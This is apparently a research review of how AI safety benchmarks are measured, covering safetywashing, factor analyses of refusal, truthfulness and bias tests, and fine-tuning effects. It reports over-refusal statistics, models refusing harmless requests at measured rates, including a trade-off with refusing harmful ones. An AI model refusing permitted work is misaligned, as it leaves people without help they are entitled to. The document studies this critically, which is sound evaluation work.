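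Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (answering beyond what one knows). They used system prompts to set 12 models to seven levels of each propensity, then estimated the levels from the models' answers to about 250 items. The intended and estimated levels correlated at 0.9 or more in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but for extraversion only four models reached 0.9. The estimates therefore usually follow deliberate changes in behaviour, but a tendency set by a prompt, such as recklessness, is easier to estimate than one nobody intended.

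Propensity ratings improved forecasts slightly. On six ordinary benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared random forests that used only ADeLe's ratings with ones that also used ratings for three of the propensities. On benchmarks left out of training, the extra ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068), with gains for 10 of 12 models. On new items from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The experiment does not show that a propensity measured on one dataset predicts behaviour on another, because the added ratings described the test items rather than the models' measured propensities.

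A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), offers more material for that second test. It released rubrics for 28 propensities and 8,376 items written by a language model. The propensities include need for power and Machiavellianism, but none is named refusal or honesty. To check whether the items match their rubrics, a second language model used the rubrics to infer each item's intended band. It recovered both limits of the band exactly for 30.5% of the items and to within one level for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to measure any model, so its value for forecasting safety results is unknown.

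## Which safety scores mostly track general capability

Some safety scores are easy to forecast because they depend mostly on how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first paper to measure this across a wide range of safety benchmarks. Its title refers to presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. A developer could do this unintentionally by training a larger model and then reporting that its truthfulness score had gone up.

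### Correlating safety scores with a capability score

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, standardised the results and took the first principal component, which accounted for 71% of the variance. Each model's capability score was its position on that component, and scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, the first component accounted for 78% of the variance.

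They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Safety test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
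| QuALITY | More correct answers about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | More correct answers about people from different social groups | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | More equal decisions across social groups | 0.33 |
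| HarmBench, direct requests | Less compliance with harmful requests | −0.18 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Less compliance when the prompt tries to get round refusal | −0.31 |
| BBQ, no answer in the text | Fewer unsupported guesses about people | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Fewer ethical violations in text games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
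| WMDP | Less knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The table includes QuALITY because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

WMDP scores depend on capability at least as much as TruthfulQA scores do. The capability score accounts for about 78% of the variance in models' WMDP ranks and 66% for TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because making a model more capable lowers its score, but a negative correlation is as useful for predicting results as a positive one of the same strength.

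How closely a safety score tracks capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers correlated with capability at only 0.33. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and a weak model can give that answer as easily as a strong one. When answers also had to be informative to count, the correlation rose to 0.73.

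The Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), also tracks general capability. It is the sum of two terms, and lower is better. The first term, the average of (accuracy − confidence)², measures calibration. The second, the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 80% confident and right 95% of the time is worse calibrated but scores better, at 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. With the scale reversed, Brier scores correlated with MMLU accuracy at 0.96. The square root of the calibration term alone correlated at 0.20.

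The smaller correlations in the table are imprecise. With 26 models, the 95% interval around −0.37 runs from roughly −0.66 to 0.02. The uncertainty is actually greater than that because the models come from only eight or so families, and eight of the 26 are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes. The models also range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to push correlations up.

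### Release dates and classes of model

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the results on the forum LessWrong. A reader called shash42 objected that the correlations might describe the history of AI progress more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety training, so the two kinds of score could rise together even if capability had no effect on safety. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, WMDP would start to correlate positively with capability. An analyst could also lower a correlation on purpose by picking models with a lot of safety training.

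adamk, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the correlations depend on the chosen models and benchmarks and don't establish a causal connection. The reply was that the method makes most sense within a class of models, meaning models that developers produced with the same mix of training techniques, or even within a single family. The paper goes only part of the way, by analysing base and chat models separately.

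Differences in refusal training can't explain the correlations for the base models, which have had no refusal training. Those correlations were 0.84 for BBQ questions with an answer in the text, 0.70 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA and −0.91 for WMDP. This answers only part of the objection, because release date may still contribute, since newer base models also have better training data.

Refusal scores on human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.79 with general capability among base models and −0.31 among chat models. A plausible reason is that a base model's ability largely determines whether it can produce a usable harmful answer, while a chat model's answer also depends on how its developer trained it to refuse.

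Claude Sonnet 4.5 is already an example of what shash42 expected for WMDP, although it refused questions instead of having had knowledge removed. Desai and colleagues gave it a sample of 1,000 WMDP questions and counted refusals as wrong answers. It refused 666, so it could get at most 334 right, when guessing among four options would get about 250. By this score, a highly capable model looks much like one that knows little biology or chemistry. If many capable models behaved this way, WMDP's correlation with capability would weaken.

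### BenchMIRT's two dimensions

Ren and colleagues decided in advance which benchmarks measured capability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, uses a method that is given no information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper applies multidimensional item response theory to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models.

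Ai2 found the same two main dimensions each time it ran the analysis. It called them general reasoning and safety, and calculated how each benchmark's ordinary score correlates with them across the 100 models.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning dimension | Correlation with safety dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 0.94 | −0.20 |
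| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| IFEval | Reasoning | 0.72 | −0.34 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| JailbreakTrigger | Safety | 0.27 | −0.91 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Safety | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| WildGuardTest | Safety | 0.40 | −0.87 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
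| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

In the safety column, a correlation of −0.90 means that a benchmark tracks safety very closely, because models that do well on jailbreak tests have low values on the safety dimension. The direction of a factor is arbitrary, and reversing this one would change only the signs of the correlations.

Six of the ten safety benchmarks have correlations between −0.84 and −0.91 with this dimension. They mainly test whether a model gives in to harmful requests or jailbreaks, so "refusal of harmful requests" would be a more exact name for the dimension. XSTest depends on both dimensions. About half of its prompts are harmless but look dangerous, and a model loses marks for refusing them. ToxiGen is weakly related to both dimensions, probably because it is nearly saturated, with an average score of 92%.

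BBQ and WMDP belong with the reasoning benchmarks. BBQ's correlation with reasoning is 0.85, higher than that of four of the six benchmarks meant to measure reasoning (GPQA, IFEval, MATH and MuSR). Its correlation with safety is −0.06, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. WMDP's correlation with reasoning is −0.89, the same figure Ren and colleagues found for chat models using an older sample and a different method.

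Ai2 also tested whether the dimensions help to predict individual answers. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the held-out results, compared with 70% for a simpler rule that predicts each answer from the model's overall score on that benchmark. These predictions used the model's answers to other questions from the same benchmark, so the test doesn't show how well BenchMIRT would predict results on a new one. A plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their likely performance on random held-out questions.

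All 100 models came out by March 2025, and Ai2 says the results may not describe newer ones. It also says a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, which is a serious limitation because six of the ten safety benchmarks test much the same behaviour. The statistical methods also carry some risk. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that standard methods were designed for. The difference is large here, with more than 340 questions for every model. The findings on BBQ and WMDP are more reliable than most because other researchers reached them with simpler methods.

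### How weak reasoning looks like bias

Desai and colleagues give the BBQ question about strength in full: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The model can choose John, Maria or "not answerable", and the last is correct. A wrong answer lowers the accuracy score by the same amount whether it comes from prejudice or careless reading.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions like this. The first reads every question correctly but gives the stereotyped answer to 10 of them, so it scores 90%. The second is unbiased but misreads 30 questions and picks one of the three options at random for each. It gets the other 70 right and about 10 more by chance, so it scores about 80% and looks more biased than the first. If its developer improves its reading until it misreads only six questions, its score rises to about 96% with no change in how it treats men and women.

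The models make different errors: the first always picks the stereotyped person, while the second picks John and Maria equally often. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often. Desai and colleagues looked at the documents that accompanied major model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure in their collection reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

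BBQ also contains questions that the passage answers. If the passage added that Maria can lift twice as much as John, the correct answer would be Maria, and a model would need to read the passage properly to find it. Ren and colleagues scored the two kinds of question separately, and only scores on the answerable questions tracked capability in chat models (0.77). The more capable chat models did slightly worse, if anything, on the questions with no answer. Careless reading may therefore explain little of the variation on those questions, at least among chat models from 2024. Ai2 reports a single figure for BBQ, 0.85, which could come mainly from the answerable questions.

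Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's correlations match its label as a bias benchmark. Its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), which means that it fits better with reasoning. They had reason to expect this before running the test, because the factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had linked BBQ to reasoning.

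Their test also bears on the objection about release dates. If BBQ resembled reasoning tests only because scores on both improved over the years, the result should have shrunk when each period was tested separately. It was 0.12 for the 27 models released before October 2024 and no smaller, at 0.18, for the 26 released later.

### What a capability-laden score predicts

A safety score that depends mainly on capability will seem to transfer to any other test that depends on capability. Suppose BBQ and a new safety test each correlate with reasoning at 0.85 and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. This correlation isn't evidence that low bias carries over to the new test, because it comes entirely from reasoning. MMLU-Pro, which has no questions about bias but correlates with reasoning at 0.97, would predict the new result better than BBQ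 does, with a correlation of 0.97 × 0.85, or 0.82.

The same arithmetic gives a much lower figure for tests of refusal. HarmBench correlates with reasoning at 0.32, so if it shared only reasoning with BBQ, the two would correlate at 0.27. A BBQ score would then account for about 7% of the variance in HarmBench scores. This matters for validation by cluster because an evaluator who grouped benchmarks by their raw scores would put BBQ in a reasoning cluster. A good BBQ score would help predict how a model does on science questions and logic puzzles, but would hardly help predict how it responds to harmful requests.

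A safety property can be real and important even if it correlates highly with capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits their users. Ren and colleagues argue that such properties will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should concentrate on those that won't. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Someone deciding where a result applies needs to know how much the safety score adds once capability is known. In BenchMIRT's data, reasoning accounts for 72% of the variance in BBQ scores, and bias, sampling noise and everything else account for the remaining 28%.

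### Capability and safety in fine-tuned models

Training can change capability and safety at the same time, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that evaluators should measure both. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless datasets, gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts, and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text, to judge the answers.

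After fine-tuning on ARC, a dataset of science questions answered with a single letter, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 78% to 87% on those questions, but its rate of harmful responses appeared to rise from 27% to 49%. When the researchers read the responses, they found that Qwen models trained this way often answered unsafe prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, counting the model's lost ability to hold a conversation as a loss of safety.

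Capability also affects which mitigation looks best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters, with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the result afterwards to preserve safety training. These are their figures for Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
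| LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, settings chosen for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, settings chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A developer who looked only at harmful responses would choose the third version, which loses most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The fourth is almost as safe and keeps nearly all the accuracy. SafeLoRA did not always help. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on harder science questions, even the safest SafeLoRA version was less accurate than LoRA (68% against 78%) and slightly more harmful (6.6% against 5.7%).

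The choice of safety test could also reverse a conclusion. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another. These experiments cover small models, English prompts and one family of fine-tuning methods, so the effects may differ in size for frontier models.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether the answers to safety prompts are coherent, for example by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a separate language model. The check is needed because a damaged model can look either less safe or safer than it is. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of biology gets a better safety score on WMDP.

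## How many different things safety benchmarks measure

BBQ and WMDP mostly track capability, but setting them aside still leaves dozens of safety benchmarks with no obvious way to group them. Three studies from the second half of 2026 used models' scores to find out which of these benchmarks, or which of their items, measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors across eight safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order. Stewart and colleagues asked whether HarmBench measures a single attribute. All three teams concluded that one safety score is not enough, but they found different clusters.

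### Three factors from eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran 192 chat models on more than 5,000 prompts from eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB). The other three are OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, Health-ORSC, which covers borderline health questions, and TruthfulQA. The factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

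One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The fit was still below the usual standard with two factors (CFI 0.88) but good with three (CFI 0.97), so the researchers kept three.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | 1 |
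| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

A model's refusal strictness predicts about 42% of the variance in contextual harm and almost none of the variance in truthfulness.

Refusal strictness is the best supported of the three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so each predicts 79% of the variance in the other. The other two factors each depend on a single pair of benchmarks, and these pairs are much less correlated. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52 (27% of the variance), and AdvBench and Health-ORSC at 0.58 (34%). The average correlation within a wider group of five harm benchmarks is 0.57, so AdvBench and Health-ORSC are hardly more correlated than harm benchmarks usually are. They form a separate factor mainly because they lack the strong negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard.

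The names fit loosely. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests with little context, and Do-Not-Answer is a refusal test but falls under truthfulness. In a forum post about the work, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they "eyeballed" the names and that the names need more validation.

The contextual harm factor may reflect how benchmarks are scored more than it reflects contextual harm. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, which searches an answer for set phrases. A model that refuses in unusual words could lose marks on both, and the two scores would correlate because of wording. Rescoring both benchmarks with a language model as judge would test this explanation.

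The third factor is also the least certain statistically. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked it by fitting multidimensional item response theory directly to the items and predicting the answers of models they had left out of the fit. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of those answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. They therefore treat "at least two" as the firm result and the third factor as modest further structure.

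### Testing each factor with 25 items

If a factor is real, a short test should be enough to estimate a new model's score on it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each factor from items that separate models well. They chose the items using three quarters of the models, tested the items on the remaining quarter, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

| Factor | Error with chosen items | Error with random items | Rank correlation with chosen items | Rank correlation with random items |
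|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests together use 75 items, less than 2% of the full set. But 25 random items rank models well on two of the factors, so most of this reduction is possible without selecting items. Choosing items carefully helps most with truthfulness.

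Adaptive testing, which picks each new item based on the model's earlier answers, needed even fewer items. With about ten items, it estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. On five of the eight benchmarks, its advantage over random selection had disappeared by 50 items.

Errors may be larger than these for a new model family, because the splits did not keep related models together. The tests also share the limits of the benchmarks they are based on. As the researchers point out, reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

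### The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal

Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures this over-refusal of harmless requests, correlate with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench at between −0.67 and −0.77. *OR-Bench* (2024) was the first large-scale test of over-refusal, with 80,000 prompts and a hard subset of about 1,000. It also included 600 toxic prompts, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models handle requests that shift power, credits both OR-Bench and the smaller XSTest with finding the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

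The trade-off makes simple averages misleading. If an evaluator averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a strict model gains on the first two and loses on the third, so very different models can get the same average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced models' ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score always meant a stricter model, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it gives higher scores to models that over-refuse. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones needs a separate score for each.

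Other studies found the same tendency to different degrees. Desai and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, with both scored so that higher is better. The correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones. Developers may be getting better at training models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but each group has fewer than 30 models, so the change could be due to chance.

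*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses newly generated prompts instead of published ones, which models may have seen in training. Its harmful requests are drawn from a database of AI incidents and its harmless ones from Wikipedia topics. In its published scores for 14 models, safety on harmful requests has a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rate of answering harmless ones. The Claude 3.5 model it tested was safe on 99.3% of harmful requests but answered only 67.8% of harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered all the harmless requests but was safe on only 55.5% of the harmful ones.

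The main counter-evidence comes from Al Hasan and Biswas's *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). Across 21 open models, they found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032) and concluded that the two failures are independent. The result depends heavily on one model, Airavata-7B, which refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Recalculating from the published rates without Airavata gives a correlation of −0.40, about as strong as the trade-off Desai and colleagues found.

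Al Hasan and Biswas are right that the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones doesn't always hold. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. In newer data from Deniz and colleagues, a Claude 4.5 model was safe on 93.2% of harmful requests and answered 96.8% of harmless ones. An evaluator can expect a stricter model to over-refuse more, but has to test a particular model on both harmful and harmless prompts to know whether it does.

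### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Desai and colleagues covered many kinds of safety besides refusal. They grouped 39 safety benchmarks under seven concepts and 17 capability benchmarks under four, based on how the papers introducing the benchmarks described them. They then dropped four benchmarks because they were saturated and four more because scores depended on whether models followed an answer format. That left 48 benchmarks, with scores from 53 models.

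Benchmarks with the same capability label ranked models fairly consistently, but those with the same safety label often did not. The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The gap was larger for models released from October 2024 onwards (0.38) than for earlier ones (0.21), so older models don't explain it.

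Excluding summarisation, two benchmarks with different capability labels correlated just as strongly, on average, as two with the same label. Knowing that one test is for "reasoning" and another for "knowledge" therefore does little to help an evaluator predict how similarly the two tests will rank models. The "safety" label is unhelpful for a different reason, which is that it covers tests that rank models differently.

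The researchers also compared benchmarks item by item. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first giving each model one trait shared by both benchmarks, then a separate trait for each. Suppose one model passes 90% of the items on test A and 40% on test B, and another does the reverse. With a shared trait, the two models look about equal and the predictions for both are poor, so using separate traits improves them. If both tests rank the models identically, adding a second trait barely improves the predictions.

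The table shows how much the accuracy of the predictions, measured by AUROC, rose with separate traits.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

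Separate traits help nearly three times as much within safety concepts as within capability concepts. The gains are small in absolute terms, partly because both methods also estimate each item's difficulty, which is enough to predict many of the answers. Refusal benchmarks do better than the average safety concept, consistent with the close link between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

The figure of 0.062 does not show that refusal and over-refusal are unrelated, because they could be opposite ends of one dimension, as in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis, and still produce a large gain. The shared-trait method assumes that more of the trait always raises a model's chance of passing, so it cannot represent two tests that reward opposite behaviour. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of some privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests for this reason, but they mention no reversal for over-refusal.

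Desai and colleagues checked whether some individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with tests of the same property or with capability tests. DecodingTrust-Fair asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of attributes, including race and gender. It then measures how much the predictions differ between groups. Real incomes differ between groups, so a model that knows more about incomes may produce larger gaps and get a worse fairness score. Ignoring sign, the benchmark's correlations with knowledge tests were on average 0.14 stronger than those with other bias tests. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any group of capability tests.

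### Scoring format as a confounder

Two benchmarks can correlate because they ask questions or mark answers in the same way. Bias tests show this. Some score race and gender separately, so Desai and colleagues could check whether BBQ's gender score correlates more strongly with BBQ's own race score or with another benchmark's gender score. On average, the correlation between scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores from different benchmarks that target the same group. A good gender result on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about gender bias on another.

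The team then tested the effect of scoring format on benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They sorted these into multiple choice, written answers that must match a reference exactly, and written answers marked by a language model. They used a regression over all pairs of benchmarks to estimate how much sharing a format or a concept contributed to the correlation. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model marked the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

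This is a serious warning for anyone building clusters from scores, but the second pair of coefficients is hard to interpret. In this sample, language models mark all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The benchmarks marked by language models are therefore nearly the same set as the refusal benchmarks, and a regression can barely separate the two categories. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks share a format under this definition, and their scores are hard to tell apart anyway, which also lowers the coefficient for concept.

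The one exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, in which a model picks the safer of two options. It clustered with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests that use written answers, and it correlated at about 0.5 with a law-school admissions test and a synthetic reasoning test. But format may not fully explain this result, because recognising the safer option is also a different task from declining a harmful request. A better test of the effect of format would score several refusal and several reasoning benchmarks with both multiple-choice and written answers.

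### Several kinds of refusal inside HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues used published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

The HarmBench items in this data are of three kinds: 199 direct harmful requests (called "standard"), 99 harmful requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers tested whether a statistical model with a separate refusal trait for each kind predicted hidden answers better than one with a single refusal trait. The three-trait model had a log-loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-trait model, which means that the typical probability it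 gave to the actual outcomes was 77% rather than 72%. A model with seven traits, one for each type of harm, predicted almost exactly as well (0.255), so the number of kinds of refusal remains unclear.

The standard and contextual traits correlated at 0.785. The copyright trait correlated less with both, at 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful.

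Most of the evidence against a single trait comes from the copyright items. When the researchers removed them, using separate traits for standard and contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, although two traits still predicted better than one in all five rounds of testing. A developer could therefore use a model's result on standard requests to predict its result on contextual ones fairly well, but would predict its result on copyright poorly.

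The researchers also tested for differential item functioning, where models from different groups have different chances of passing an item even when their overall ability is the same. Open models passed 51% of HarmBench items and closed models passed 78%, but no item showed differential functioning, because the gap disappeared when the researchers compared models of similar ability.

For each item, the main test sorts models into three bands by estimated ability and compares the two groups within each band. If 8 of 10 models from one developer pass an item and 2 of 5 from another do, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, so the odds ratio is 6. The test combines the three bands into one ratio. To set a cutoff, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 tables of answers with no group differences and recorded the largest ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio exceeded 95% of these largest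 ratios.

One study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. With one score for all of HarmBench, the test flagged 13 items. With separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items, and models matched on the relevant score, it flagged only one. A second method gave a similar fall, from 17 to 2.

A score that combines different skills can produce such flags by itself. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing direct requests, another's are better at withholding copyrighted text, and their totals are equal. The second developer's models will pass more copyright items, so the test will flag those items. If the evaluator matches models on their copyright score instead of their total, the difference can disappear.

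The fall from 13 flagged items to 1 somewhat overstates the change. Under a looser cutoff, applied to each item separately, the number of flagged items fell from 94 to 50, and chance alone would produce about 20. Some of the remaining flags may reflect real differences between the developers. Others may arise because models from one company share training methods and so are not fully independent. Separate scores can also hide a real difference, because the researchers estimated each ability from the same items they were testing. They do not claim that the two developers' models behave alike once the scores are separate.

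### Why the studies find different clusters

| Study | Models | Unit of analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight benchmarks | Three factors, of which at least two are well supported |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks, and items from 37 of them | Benchmarks with the same safety label often disagree |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 398 items from one benchmark | More than one kind of refusal |

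Much of the difference comes from which benchmarks each study used. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no tests of bias, privacy or sycophancy, so they could not find factors for those areas. BenchMIRT's ten safety benchmarks mostly tested refusal, and its analysis produced a single safety dimension. None of the three studies included tests of models acting as agents with tools.

The factor a test is assigned to also depends on which other benchmarks are in the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues placed TruthfulQA in a truthfulness factor, but their analysis included no capability benchmarks. Desai and colleagues classed a multiple-choice version as a knowledge test, following HELM. Ren and colleagues had found that scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA correlate strongly with capability, while the share of written answers that are truthful correlates only weakly. The first two studies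 may therefore have measured different things under the same name.

Deniz and colleagues give an extreme example of how the mix of tests can affect an average. They compared models' rankings on their new harmful prompts with the rankings from a leaderboard's average of nine safety tests. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was −0.016, so the average predicted which of two models would be safer on the new prompts no better than a coin toss. Seven of the nine tests measure refusal of harmful requests, and the other two check whether a model's output contains harmful language. With the seven refusal tests alone, τ was 0.670, so about five in six pairs were in the same order.

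They argue that mixing different attributes is a general fault of safety leaderboards, citing a similar check on HELM Safety, but their HELM figures don't support this well. On the ten models both leaderboards cover, HELM's overall average agreed with the new prompts slightly better than its refusal tests did (0.600 against 0.511). Mixing can ruin an average, depending on which tests are included and which models are compared.

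Scoring can change the results too. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same answers. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed most about answers that opened with a disclaimer or gave partial help. Many of the rates were also close to zero, which left little variation to correlate. Desai and colleagues rescored four refusal and over-refusal benchmarks with a second judge, and all their main findings held. A new judge may therefore change individual scores considerably without changing the broad pattern.

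HarmBench looks coherent in one study and divided in another because the studies used different units of analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started from a single HarmBench ability estimate for each model, which hides any divisions inside the benchmark. They also used 296 of its items, 196 of them standard requests, so they probably left out the copyright items that caused most of the division in Stewart and colleagues' data. The two results are compatible because HarmBench's harmful requests can rank models much as SORRY-Bench does, even though a total score that includes copyright items mixes two behaviours.

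### Weak correlation and many-sided concepts

Safety tests can be good even if they correlate weakly with each other. Desai and colleagues compare them to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that need not go together. Doctors would keep both of these signs in the score even if they correlated weakly, because a problem with either matters. Bias may be similar. A model could avoid stereotypes when answering questions and still treat loan applicants unequally, so a thorough evaluation would have to cover both.

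Safety concepts can also depend on the user, the setting and the standard of acceptable behaviour. Two refusal benchmarks may disagree because they apply different standards. *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary", because a model can respond helpfully without refusing or giving the harmful answer. One benchmark might reward such a response and another penalise it, and both could be measuring what their authors intended.

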